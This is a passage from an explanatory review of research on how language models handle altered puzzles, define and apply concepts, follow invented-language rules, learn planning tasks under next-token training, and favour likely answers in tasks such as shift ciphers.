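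In the easy version there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple one can now meet a yellow one, and then every chameleon is maroon. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 79.4 per cent of the originals and 17.5 per cent of the easy versions. OpenAI's o3, the best model on the easy versions, solved 87.6 per cent of the originals and 74.2 per cent of the easy versions.

For 64 of the puzzles, Malek and colleagues also made a third version with the same easy logic in a new setting. The chameleons became football fans who switch to the third team whenever supporters of two different teams meet.

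| Accuracy on 64 puzzles (%) | Original | Easy, familiar wording | Easy, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison, because the logic is the same in both. All nine models did better with the new wording. The gap was 19 points for GPT-4o and 5 points, or about three puzzles, for o3. Two of the models wrote the first drafts of the new versions, which may have made the wording a little easier for models to follow.

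*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) extends the idea to 149 altered versions of 25 logic puzzles. Models solved the originals almost perfectly but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions, sometimes because they recalled a solution that no longer applied.

### Defining a concept and then using it

A chatbot can explain an idea well and still fail to apply it, which users may not expect. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but then completed an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

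Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. They call a minimal set of questions a keystone if any person who answers all of them correctly must have understood the concept. A model that passes the keystone but gets other cases of the concept wrong has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

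The main experiment used definitions as the keystone. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. The models then judged whether examples fitted the concept, wrote their own examples, and edited examples so that they did or didn't fit. The potemkin rate is the share of wrong answers on concepts that the model had defined correctly. It averaged 0.55 for judging and 0.40 for both writing and editing. For writing, it ranged from 0.23 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.62 for Qwen2-VL.

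The figure of 0.55 is double the models' actual error rate in judging examples, which was about 28 per cent. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the rate so that 1 would mean chance, since guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right. They did not double the rates for writing and editing, so those can't be compared directly with the rate for judging.

A more serious problem is that the argument depends on how people would do, which the study did not measure. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make. But many students can recite a definition and then misapply it, and the researchers acknowledge that we might want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before we believed they understood it. They therefore tried longer keystones, which also required correct judgments of several examples, and found only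 modest improvements. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model then got ten more questions right. A model with a 95 per cent chance of getting each question right would pass only about 60 per cent of the time.

Mancoridis and colleagues also had models check their own work. Each model answered a question from a standard exam, wrote five related questions, answered them, some deliberately wrongly, and then graded the answers in separate conversations. Models disagreed with the expected grade about 31 per cent of the time, and doubling that figure gives a potemkin rate of 0.62. The researchers call this a lower bound because a model can also overlook its own mistakes, but it is one only if every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept. In their example, a model correctly works out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then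 rejects its own answer. It could have done so by miscounting generations, even if it understood what third cousins are.

The third measure weakens the case that a single defect explains all these results. Models wrote an example of a concept and later judged whether it was one. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves most, with doubled rates of 0.64 and 0.61, while OpenAI's o3-mini rarely did, at 0.03. Yet o3-mini did worse than both of them in the exam-based test. Even so, a correct definition was weak evidence that these models would use the concept correctly.

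### Languages that nobody speaks

Researchers can invent a language to get text that no model could have copied. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described several invented languages to models in ordinary English and asked for stories or translations in them. The descriptions contained rules but no examples of correct answers. The researchers wanted to test a strong version of the claim that models are parrots, which holds that surface patterns, such as which tokens tend to occur together, explain everything models do.

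They used five settings: GPT-4o (listed as GPT-4 in the paper's table of model details), Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with and without its step-by-step "thinking" mode, OLMo 2 32B, and Llama 3 70B. Only Llama was a base model. Each setting produced 50 separate outputs for each rule, usually spread over three wordings of the prompt.

The first family of rules tests whether models use rare letter pairs just because the pairs appear in the prompt. One prompt is a request for a story in a language built from dozens of pairs that are rare in English, such as VF, PX and ZD. Another includes the same list and a statement that such a language would be possible, but is a request for a story in English. If models only repeated pairs from the prompt, the two stories would contain similar numbers of them.

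In the second family, the task is to write English with an extra, irrelevant verb in every clause, marked with the ending "-qw". One of the researchers' examples is "Birds chirped twerkqw in the trees". Neighbouring verbs in ordinary text are usually related, so familiar patterns make the rule harder to follow. A second version of the prompt adds that the extra verb should feel random and be unrelated to the first. Zimmerman and colleagues used lists of numbers like those in word embeddings to score how similar the two verbs were in meaning, with 1 for the closest match.

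| Median result | Rare pairs, told to write English (%) | Rare pairs, told to use them (%) | Verb similarity, "irrelevant" | Verb similarity, "random" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 56.6 | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3, thinking | 2.1 | 62.9 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3, no thinking | 4.2 | 39.6 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.6 | 70.7 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 (base) | 0.0 | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.34 |

(For GPT-4o, OLMo and Qwen with thinking, the rare-pair figures leave out material such as repeated instructions and written reasoning. The other two rows include everything.)

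The four post-trained settings clearly distinguished a list they were told to use from one they were only told about. When only told about the list, they still used slightly more of the rare pairs in the English stories than when the prompt didn't mention them. Their choice of verbs changed just as sharply with the instructions. A preference for words that often occur together does not easily explain why a model would choose less related verbs when instructed to.

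The results for the base model are much weaker. Llama used more rare pairs when told to than in an ordinary story, but its outputs did not differ reliably from those it wrote after only seeing the list. Its verbs shifted in the direction the rule required, but it produced only 68 correctly marked verbs for the first version of the rule and 131 for the second. Fifty stories of 20 sentences should have contained about a thousand. Some of its other outputs turned into homework assignments or the acknowledgements of a research paper. Since a base model has had no training in following instructions, these failures don't show that it missed the meaning of the rules.

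The translation rules are the most demanding. In the first task, language A marks the past tense with "-qw", while language B uses "-jx" for the past and "-qw" for the future. The verb "qtoqw" ("smiled") should therefore become "qtojx", and a model that copied the ending would write "will smile". The model must also change the word order and turn "Mary's mother" into "pxmqiMary", or "she-before-Mary".

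Zimmerman and colleagues report that every model's answers were closer to the correct translation than random strings were. This is a weak test, because the original sentence and its translation share a name and the roots of both verbs. Several of Llama's answers were copies of the original sentence, and others were in English. Such answers would probably still be closer than random strings, even though they translate nothing into language B.

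A second translation task removes this overlap by writing everything in digits and punctuation. The digit 8 means "cat", 0 is a space, 35 is "she" and 354 is "her", and an exclamation mark adds the meaning "happy" to a verb. "Her mother's cat was happy" becomes "354075608095!-". Qwen with thinking got the full two-sentence translation exactly right in at least four of its 50 attempts. Its median similarity to the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.65, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for both OLMo and Llama. The correct answer is a 26-character string that makes no sense without the rules, so even four exact answers are strong evidence that the model worked it out from them.

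Zimmerman and colleagues conclude only that some abstraction based on meaning exists. They don't claim that the models reason, that they understand as people do, or that the experiment identifies what happens inside them. They also warn against using five settings to compare designs or sizes. Their results are good evidence against the strong reading of the parrot slogan, at least for the post-trained models. They don't refute Bender and Koller's argument, because a model could follow every rule about 8 and "cat" without being able to recognise a cat.

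### How much one answer can show

Memorised material may let a model pass a test without working anything out, or cause it to fail a changed version of a famous puzzle that it could otherwise solve. Inventing new material helps, but researchers can rarely be certain that it is new. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases and found no relevant matches. However, they could not search GPT-4o's private training data, and during early trials ChatGPT seemed to retain fragments of one rule weeks later.

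Small changes to a prompt can affect results as much as the ability being tested. Wu and colleagues usually got better answers by adding "Let's think step by step", but the same words made PaLM-2 substantially worse at ordinary addition. The verb experiment shows this even more clearly. When the instructions called the extra verb "irrelevant", models chose near-synonyms or repeated the first verb, and a researcher who stopped there might have concluded that the models couldn't ignore familiar patterns. Adding one more explanation to the prompt reduced the similarity from 0.90 to 0.20 across all outputs.

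Human scores help show whether a model fails because it lacks understanding or because the task is hard. Wu and colleagues suggest that people would manage the altered rules given enough time, but they didn't test anyone. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that a model lacks a rule when the task is hard. Suppose a model that has learned the rule gets 95 per cent of the items right, and one that follows familiar wording gets 10 per cent. A wrong answer then divides the odds that the model has learned the rule by 18. If the items are so fiddly that even a model with the rule gets only 60 per cent right, a wrong answer divides those odds by only 2.25.

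A correct answer can also mislead a grader who checks nothing else. On the easy chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered "yes", but it did so by adapting the argument about remainders from the original puzzle. It showed that this argument no longer ruled out an all-maroon island, but did not mention that the purple and yellow chameleons could simply pair off.

Both calculations also assume that a model either has the rule or doesn't. If a model has a general method and a memorised one that compete, as happens in some language models, no single answer can show which it relies on. Researchers would need to test many items that vary wording, familiarity and difficulty separately to measure how often the general method determines the answer, and under what conditions.

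## Planning problems that next-token training fails to teach

A model may give a wrong answer because a memorised method overrides a general one, or because it never learned the general method. Critics of next-token prediction often say that it cannot teach a model to plan. They usually argue either that small errors compound as a model generates a long text, or that training can fail to produce a good predictor in the first place. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, showed that these are separate problems with different remedies.

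Neither argument shows that planning is impossible in principle for next-token predictors. The probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so every body of text, including text by people who plan carefully, has a next-token predictor that matches it, but training may not find it.

### Errors that compound

Suppose a model solves a problem in 100 steps and gets each step right with probability 0.99, as long as all the earlier steps were right. The chance of getting the whole solution right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For 200 steps, it is about 0.13.

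This arithmetic assumes that the error rate stays at 1 per cent however much correct work the model has already written. It also assumes that each step has only one acceptable form, which is true of the digits in a sum but not of the words in a letter. Finally, it assumes that the model never repairs a mistake. If the model noticed and corrected nine mistakes out of ten, the effective error rate would be 0.1 per cent, and the chance of a correct solution would rise to 0.90.

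The argument also depends on the assumption that the model has learned to predict each step well. If it has, a program that checks the steps and backtracks after a mistake could still get a good plan out of it. Bachmann and Nagarajan were more worried that teacher forcing might prevent the model from learning to predict the steps at all. Teacher forcing is the usual practice of training each prediction on the correct preceding tokens instead of the model's own output.

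### One hard choice

One example is a path-finding task on a star-shaped graph, in which several arms lead away from a central point. A small graph might have two arms, 7 → 3 → 9 → 4 and 7 → 5 → 1 → 8. The numbers are arbitrary labels that change from one example to the next. The prompt lists the six links in random order, such as (3, 9), (7, 5), (1, 8), (9, 4), (5, 1), (7, 3), and then gives the start, 7, and the goal, 8. The correct answer is 7, 5, 1, 8.

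With teacher forcing, the model learns from these predictions:

| Correct steps the model sees | What it must predict | Easiest method |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | Trace the arm back from 8 to 1 to 5 |
| 7, 5 | 1 | Find the link that starts with 5 |
| 7, 5, 1 | 8 | Find the link that starts with 1 |

Only the first prediction requires planning. Every later one takes a single look-up, because the model has already seen the correct arm. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

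The first prediction still contributes to the loss, but this shows only that the model is guessing and doesn't indicate how to improve. To choose the right arm, the model has to trace every link back from the goal, and a method that gets all but one link right will usually do no better than a guess. Training works through small changes that each reduce the loss a little, and here almost no small change does. If each of four steps had ten candidate operations, only one of the 10,000 combinations might work. Predicting the later nodes could have taught the model to trace the arm one link at a time, but it has already learned to predict them by looking them up.

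### Two repairs

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and the recurrent model Mamba on 200,000 examples each, all from graphs of a single shape. They also tried two changes to the training. In the first, they reversed the answer, so the model started at the goal and never had to choose between arms. In the second, called "teacherless" training, they replaced the correct earlier steps with a meaningless token, so the model had to predict the whole path from the prompt alone. In the results below, each path has five nodes.

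| Whole path correct (%) | Ordinary training | Answer reversed | Teacherless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 2 arms | 49.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Small transformer, 10 arms | 8.1 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 Large, 2 arms | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| GPT-2 Large, 10 arms | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| Mamba, 2 arms | 48.5 | 98.5 | 0.0 |
| Mamba, 10 arms | 9.3 | 99.5 | 0.0 |

After ordinary training, every model did about as well as choosing an arm at random, although all had fitted their training examples perfectly. When given a random first node, the models followed that arm to its end at least 95 per cent of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. A small transformer given the correct first node almost always completed the path, even when it was 40 steps long, so compounding errors did not cause the failure.

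Reversal worked for every model tested, so all of them could follow the links. Teacherless training was much less reliable. It failed for Mamba on every graph, and even for GPT-2 Large when the paths had 20 nodes. Usually the models could not even fit the training examples once the shortcut was gone. Where teacherless training worked, GPT-2 Large learned the nodes nearest the goal first, which suggests that it had found the backward route by itself.

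The first node is hard to learn by itself, even without the shortcut. When the researchers trained GPT-2 Large to predict only that node, it scored 50.2 per cent on graphs with two arms, about what guessing would give. The rest of the path could have helped the model learn the first node, but the shortcut removes that help.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that checking and backtracking cannot repair this failure afterwards. This claim is too strong for the star graph, since a program could generate paths until one ended at the goal. But the number of attempts needed would grow quickly with the number of choices. A route with ten two-way choices would take about a thousand random attempts.

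They also suggest, without testing it, that something similar could happen with fiction. Suppose a hero's friend betrays him in chapter two and turns out in chapter five to be a double agent. The writer had to plan the revelation before writing the betrayal. A model given the first four chapters could predict the revelation without learning to plan it, and would then write stories with arbitrary betrayals and forced explanations.

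### Conditions under which ordinary training works

In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) made the star-graph task learnable with several small changes, most of which kept both next-token prediction and teacher forcing. One was to pick a random node on the correct arm as the target during training, instead of always using the last node. Some examples then need only one backward step and others two or three, so the model can learn the shorter ones first. Training on graphs of different sizes also helped, as did training on branching trees and then testing on stars.

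In some of these experiments the look-up shortcut was available throughout, so it cannot fully explain the original failure. Frydenlund argues that the models need training examples that break the task into smaller versions of itself. The original task has no such examples, because every example requires tracing the full path back from the goal.

Frydenlund also questions whether the task tests planning. In another experiment, small models had to list the first and last node of every arm before answering. This only requires following each arm to its end, without choosing between them, yet just 4 of 80 training runs learned the task. The difficulty may lie in following a chain of links without writing it down. However, none of the changes worked reliably as the graphs grew, and most of the graphs had fewer than 50 nodes. With the original data settings, using random targets succeeded in only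 3 of 20 runs.

Next-token training can also succeed with more data if the model learns to predict the prompt as well as the answer. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary next-token transformers on up to 50 million different examples, 250 times as many as in the original study. They also trained the models to predict the list of links in the prompt, not just the answer. Most of these models solved more than 95 per cent of new problems, while models trained only on the answers failed. It isn't clear why predicting a randomly ordered list of links helps so much, but it does bring the training closer to ordinary pretraining, which normally includes every token in the loss.

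The researchers compared these models with diffusion models, which start with the whole answer hidden and fill it in over several rounds, in any order. The diffusion models needed far fewer examples, and the gap widened as the graphs grew. They filled in the path backwards from the goal, so they never had to look more than one link ahead. This advantage disappeared when both kinds of model had to predict only the first node, so it came from avoiding that hard choice rather than from being better at it.

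### A graph in memory instead of in the prompt

Next-token training can do much better when the graph is always the same. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained models to memorise the links of a single star graph with up to 50,000 nodes. The prompt contained only the goal. They also trained the models on the correct first step for three quarters of the arms, then tested them on the rest. The models chose the right first step with up to 100 per cent accuracy, although they had never seen a complete path along any of the test arms and tracing the path back from the goal took up to ten steps.

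This worked because the models had given nodes on the same arm similar embeddings. The model only had to find the neighbour of the centre that was most similar to the goal, which replaced a hard chain of look-ups with a single comparison. The same arrangement appeared when the researchers trained a model only on individual links, with no paths. It resembles the way places form a map in models of ordinary text, and according to the paper's title, nobody has fully explained why it develops.

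A model might therefore combine facts from its training text more easily than facts a user has just supplied. However, this has been shown only for artificial graphs, and the researchers note that results for similar reasoning in natural language are mixed.

### Tasks with no single right answer

Reversing the answer works well only if someone knows which end to start from. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to test whether multi-token training also helps with open-ended invention, where a model should produce many different valid and new answers. They were inspired partly by jokes such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but whoever writes the joke has to think of it before choosing "shoes" and "spies".

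The simplest of the four tasks copies this structure. The model learns a hidden network of parents and children from examples that list two siblings and then their parent, and it has to produce new examples. The natural method is to choose the parent first. But because the siblings come first in the training examples, the model can predict the parent by looking up the one they share. It then has to learn which children go together without using the parent. With 10 parents of 100 children each, there are 1,000 links between parents and children but about 100,000 ordered pairs of siblings, so learning this way takes far more data.

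In the second task, the model must find new triangles in a network it has memorised. In the other two, it must invent lists of links that form a circle or a line when put in order. No token in these three tasks is a natural starting point, so reordering the answer would not help.

The researchers scored each model by the share of its outputs that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. A 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma scored nearly five times as high on the sibling and triangle tasks with a mixture of ordinary and teacherless training as with ordinary training alone. The model trained only on next tokens failed mostly by repeating its training examples. Smaller transformers gained little or nothing from teacherless training, but small diffusion models scored up to five times as high as small next-token transformers.

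Models trained on next-token prediction learn these tasks inefficiently, but they do not fail as they do on the star graph, and the researchers expect the gap to shrink with more data. They also increased variety by putting a string of random characters before each training example and a new random string before each request. Models trained this way produced varied answers even when they always chose the most probable token.

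### Predicting several tokens ahead

Teacherless training hides the correct earlier steps. Multi-token prediction, a more common alternative, leaves them visible but adds extra outputs that predict the second token ahead, the third, and so on. After training, developers can ignore the extra outputs and generate text one token at a time.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that a small transformer could solve star graphs with two arms of five nodes when trained to predict just one additional token. It reached 100 per cent accuracy with half a million examples, while next-token training stayed at 50 per cent. They then tried trees that branch at every step, where seeing the previous node does not reveal the next one. Next-token training improved with more data and larger models on these trees, but multi-token training was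 still better in most settings, so it must do more than remove the shortcut.

The researchers explain the benefit with a proof about a simplified two-layer transformer and paths of three nodes (start, middle and end). After the model reads the start node, its extra output must predict the end node. The prompt names that node, so the first layer learns to fetch it. The second layer then only has to find the node that comes before it in the list of links. With next-token training, neither layer is much use until the other works, so both have to improve together. The researchers found the same backward pattern in a larger, eight-layer transformer.

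The gains varied widely on other puzzles. In Countdown, where the goal is to combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 60.3 per cent with next-token training to 64.9 per cent when models predicted seven tokens. In 3-SAT, where the goal is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4 to 87.5 per cent.

Predicting further ahead can also teach a model moves that do not exist. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two routes, A → C → E and B → D → E. A model trained to predict two steps learns that both C and D lead to E. Since A also leads to E in two steps, training strengthens the connection from A to D, although that move does not exist. On random graphs, predicting four tokens instead of one lowered the probability that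 a model gave to legal moves from 0.995 to 0.985. If those rates applied at every step of a 20-step route and the model sampled its moves, the chance of making only legal moves would fall from 0.90 to 0.74.

Their remedy requires the model to predict, several steps ahead, both the future token and the hidden state it will have after reading the correct tokens in between. This ties the prediction to a real route. They tested the method on the Manhattan taxi data, using the shortest routes, which had produced a poor map in the earlier study by Vafa and colleagues.

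| Share, from 0 to 1 | Next token | Eight tokens | Eight tokens and hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe finds the current intersection | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Compression | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These improvements are modest, and the models became slightly worse at telling different situations apart. For this task, training on data that covered the whole city helped much more than changing how many tokens the model predicted. Vafa and colleagues' model trained on random walks with ordinary next-token prediction did far better on compression and detours.

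### Predicting the next hidden state

A model can give the right probabilities with many arrangements of its hidden states. *NITP* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) argues that next-token training therefore constrains hidden states too little, and that they drift until most point in similar directions. Its method adds a second target, the hidden state that the model's own early layers compute at the next token. This target carries more information than the token's identity because it also reflects the context. Training pushes the final hidden state to point in the same direction as the target, after a small network translates between the two.

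The method adds about 2 per cent to the computation needed for training and nothing to the computation needed to run the model. In a model with 9 billion parameters, it raised scores by 5.7 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and by 4.3 points on a test of common sense. The researchers also report consistent gains in smaller models, down to half a billion parameters. But these tests do not isolate planning, and the target is only one token ahead, so there is no obvious reason it would help with the first choice on a star graph.

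Predicting its next hidden state well also doesn't show that a model has a world model. Wang, Cai and Hong (2026), in *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*, make this point about systems that predict a single next state and feed the prediction back in to look further ahead. Training such a system to minimise squared error teaches it to predict the average next state, and feeding that average back in can give the wrong average for later states. Suppose the next state is the current state squared, plus random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Starting from 0, the average next state is 0, so the system predicts 0 again for the second step. The true average after two steps is 1, because the second step squares the noise from the first, and the square of that noise averages 1.

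Errors also grow when the system has learned the rule almost perfectly. In one experiment, each value was 0.9 times the previous value plus noise of variance 1. The average squared error was 1.0 for one step and 5.1 for sixteen steps, close to the theoretical value of

(1 − 0.9³²)/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.08.

Unlike the errors in the 0.99 calculation, which come from the model's mistakes, these come from noise that makes the distant future harder to predict. A system that outputs only one value at each step does not represent that uncertainty. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that in simple cases like this one, the one-step rule and the size of the noise are enough to build a proper world model, as long as the system adds fresh noise at every step.

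Their experiments used small artificial time series, not language models. The argument also applies less directly to models trained with the method of Zhang and colleagues, because these models still generate text by sampling each token from a full probability distribution and then computing a new hidden state. The argument would apply to a language model that skipped the tokens and planned by repeatedly predicting its own average next state.

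### Reasoning before each prediction

Another approach is reinforcement learning during pretraining, where the model writes some reasoning before it predicts the next piece of ordinary text. Training rewards reasoning that improves the prediction, whereas post-training rewards good responses to users. On a star graph, the model could write the path backwards from the goal and then copy it in forward order, which would make the first choice as easy as the others.

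A model with room to write may still not find this method. Frydenlund let small models list the nodes of the correct arm in any order before answering. Listing them backwards would have made the task trivial, but the models did not discover this. They learned the reverse order easily only when the training examples showed it. These models learned by imitation. Reinforcement learning might find the method by rewarding attempts that happen to succeed, especially in a pretrained model trained on many worked solutions. None of the star-graph experiments above used reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether it would help as much as multi-token prediction.

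Nagarajan and colleagues doubt that written reasoning is enough for open-ended tasks. Written-reasoning methods are designed to improve one answer at a time, and it is unclear how to make them reward originality across many answers. Search would also be very slow if a model had to write out every candidate joke before choosing one.

### From small tasks to large models

Some of these objectives help larger models. Huang and colleagues cite 2024 work showing that multi-token prediction substantially improved math and programming results, and they note that DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of that year, used it. Model size seems to matter, since Nagarajan and colleagues report that the same kind of training can harm models with around 300 million parameters. The hidden-state method of Zhang and colleagues has worked in models with up to 9 billion parameters.

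It is harder to show that large models improve for the same reason as the small ones. A pretrained model's training data may already include step-by-step solutions to path-finding problems, as Bachmann and Nagarajan point out, and the model can often write out its reasoning before it has to choose. Better programming scores could come from better planning, better hidden states, or more information in each training example. The effect can also be much smaller on ordinary text. In the summarisation experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues, multi-token training made the larger GPT-2 models' summaries of news articles only slightly more varied at the same quality, and on one of the two datasets the difference was not always noticeable.

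Trainin and colleagues compared full-sized diffusion models with next-token models on Countdown, Sudoku and trip planning. The diffusion models did better on the two puzzles. On trip planning, DiffusionGemma, which Google derived from its next-token model Gemma 4, did much worse than the others, largely because its itineraries were not in the format the scoring program required. The models also differed in size, training data and post-training, so we cannot attribute even the better puzzle results to the training objective alone.

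## How the prediction objective shows in hard tasks given by users

A user who asks a chatbot to decode a message wants the correct text, however unlikely it is. Pretraining rewards a correct answer only if it is also what tends to come next. This mismatch appears in users' tasks in four ways. Models favour likely answers over correct ones, continue the mistakes in a prompt, guess when they lack the information, and use hints that the user told them to ignore. Limited ability and later training can produce the same failures, so a failure alone doesn't show that pretraining caused it.

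### Likely answers that are wrong

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for effects of next-token prediction (also called autoregression) on tasks with one right answer. They predicted that models would do better when the right answer is likely text and when the task is common online, though neither should matter to someone who solves the task by following its rules.

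One of their tasks was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, returning to "a" after "z". People on online forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers. In "owl", "o" is the 15th letter. Adding 13 gives 28, which wraps around to 2, so "o" becomes "b". Likewise, "w" becomes "j" and "l" becomes "y", so "owl" becomes "bjy". The word "own" becomes "bja", which differs only in the last letter.

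GPT-4 had to decode the sentence "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" and wrote "own" instead. Bayes' rule shows how this can happen:

P(own | bjy) / P(owl | bjy) = P(own) / P(owl) × P(bjy | own) / P(bjy | owl).

For someone who decodes perfectly, the last ratio is zero, so it doesn't matter how common "own" is. Suppose a model is slightly unsure of the cipher and treats "bjy" as only 1,000 times more probable for "owl" than for "own". If "own" is 10,000 times more likely than "owl" to end that sentence, the model will favour "own" by 10 to 1. If the cipher ratio were a million, it would favour "owl" by 100 to 1. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the models' task can be described this way, not that models carry out this calculation.

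The likely answers in the experiments were sentences from a news site. The researchers made the unlikely answers by replacing some of the words with implausible ones and shuffling the result, as in "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

| GPT-4's accuracy (%) | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | 51 | 13 |
| Put a reversed list of words back in order | 97 | 53 |
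| Decode Pig Latin ("ogsfray" for "frogs") | 83 | 28 |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83 | 2 |

The commonness of the task mattered just as much.

| Common version | Rare version | GPT-4, common (%) | GPT-4, rare (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 1 | Decode a shift of 2 | 82 | 2 |
| Join the first letters of seven words | Join the second letters | 76 | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 33 | 0 |
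| Sort words alphabetically | Sort them in reverse | 80 | 32 |

GPT-4 scored at least 50 per cent when shifting letters by 1, 3 or 13 places, the three most common shifts in a large collection of web text, and below 3 per cent on all other shifts. A person who can shift letters by one place can also shift them by two. The common version of the third task in the table, converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, is easier because many web pages contain worked examples of it.

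Sorting in reverse is probably not harder in itself, because GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82 per cent of the time in ascending order and 80 per cent in descending order. Mentions of ascending and descending order were about equally common in the web text, while mentions of alphabetical order were about 150 times as common as mentions of reverse alphabetical order.

GPT-4's mistakes also fitted the explanation. With a shift of 13, its wrong answers were usually close to the original sentence. With a shift of 10, which it could hardly decode, it sometimes produced famous lines instead, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". When a model gets little information from the cipher, its answer depends mostly on which text is common.

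McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 in a later version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. All five models did better on the common version of the sorting and acronym tasks. Claude 3 could decode some rare shifts, so it seemed to have learned a more general method, but its accuracy still jumped at a shift of 13. Asking GPT-4 to work step by step raised its cipher scores substantially but didn't remove either effect.

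### What training for reasoning changed

OpenAI trained o1, which it released in preview in September 2024, to reason in writing before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that o1 was nearly as accurate on the original rare tasks as on the common ones. On acronyms, for example, it scored 100 per cent using first letters and 99.9 per cent using second letters. But o1 still did much better when the answer was likely, with accuracy on the cipher rising from 47 per cent for the least likely sentences to 92 per cent for the most likely.

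Scores so close to 100 per cent could hide a remaining difference between common and rare tasks, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was much better at sorting the words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It decoded shift ciphers with shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answer was a likely sentence, but did better with 13 when the answer was less likely.

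The length of o1's reasoning is further evidence. In all four tasks that varied the answer, o1 used more tokens when the answer was unlikely. It also used far more tokens for the rare shift and for second-letter acronyms than for the common versions, though its accuracy was almost the same. The extra reasoning may explain why the accuracies were so close. On the other three pairs of tasks, its reasoning was about as long for both versions.

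Later work has found similar biases in other models. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) had models write a general strategy before solving a problem, which helped most with uncommon shifts. This may be because the strategies explained how to wrap around from one end of the alphabet to the other. If so, the models had part of the general method but didn't reliably use it unless it was written out first. But at a shift of 10, Llama 3.1 405B improved with this approach while GPT-4o got worse.

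*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) measured the preference for particular shifts directly. The researchers gave three small models random strings of letters and recorded the probability of each possible shift from 0 to 25. No shift fits a random string better than another, so a model without preferences would give each about 4 per cent. All three had clear preferences. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured a single shift, perhaps because Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, while Llama 3.2 3B spread its probability more widely. A general preference for small numbers could produce some of the same pattern, and asking the models for an arbitrary number between 0 and 25 would help control for this.

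These models are all much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. A current chatbot can also write a short program to decode a message, so the likelihood of the answer hardly matters. McCoy and colleagues noticed that a version of GPT-4 that could run code did much better on their tasks.

### Continuing the mistakes in a prompt

A base model has to predict text by both careful and careless writers. If a file already contains mistakes, more are likely to follow, so a good predictor assigns them a higher probability.

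In 2021 OpenAI researchers tested Codex, a GPT model they had trained further on public code, with prompts that contained subtly buggy functions. Codex wrote worse code after these prompts than after prompts with correct functions. Instructing it to write correct code did not close the gap, which was wider for larger models. Codex wrote better code when the functions in the prompt were correct, so its extra mistakes did not come from a lack of ability.

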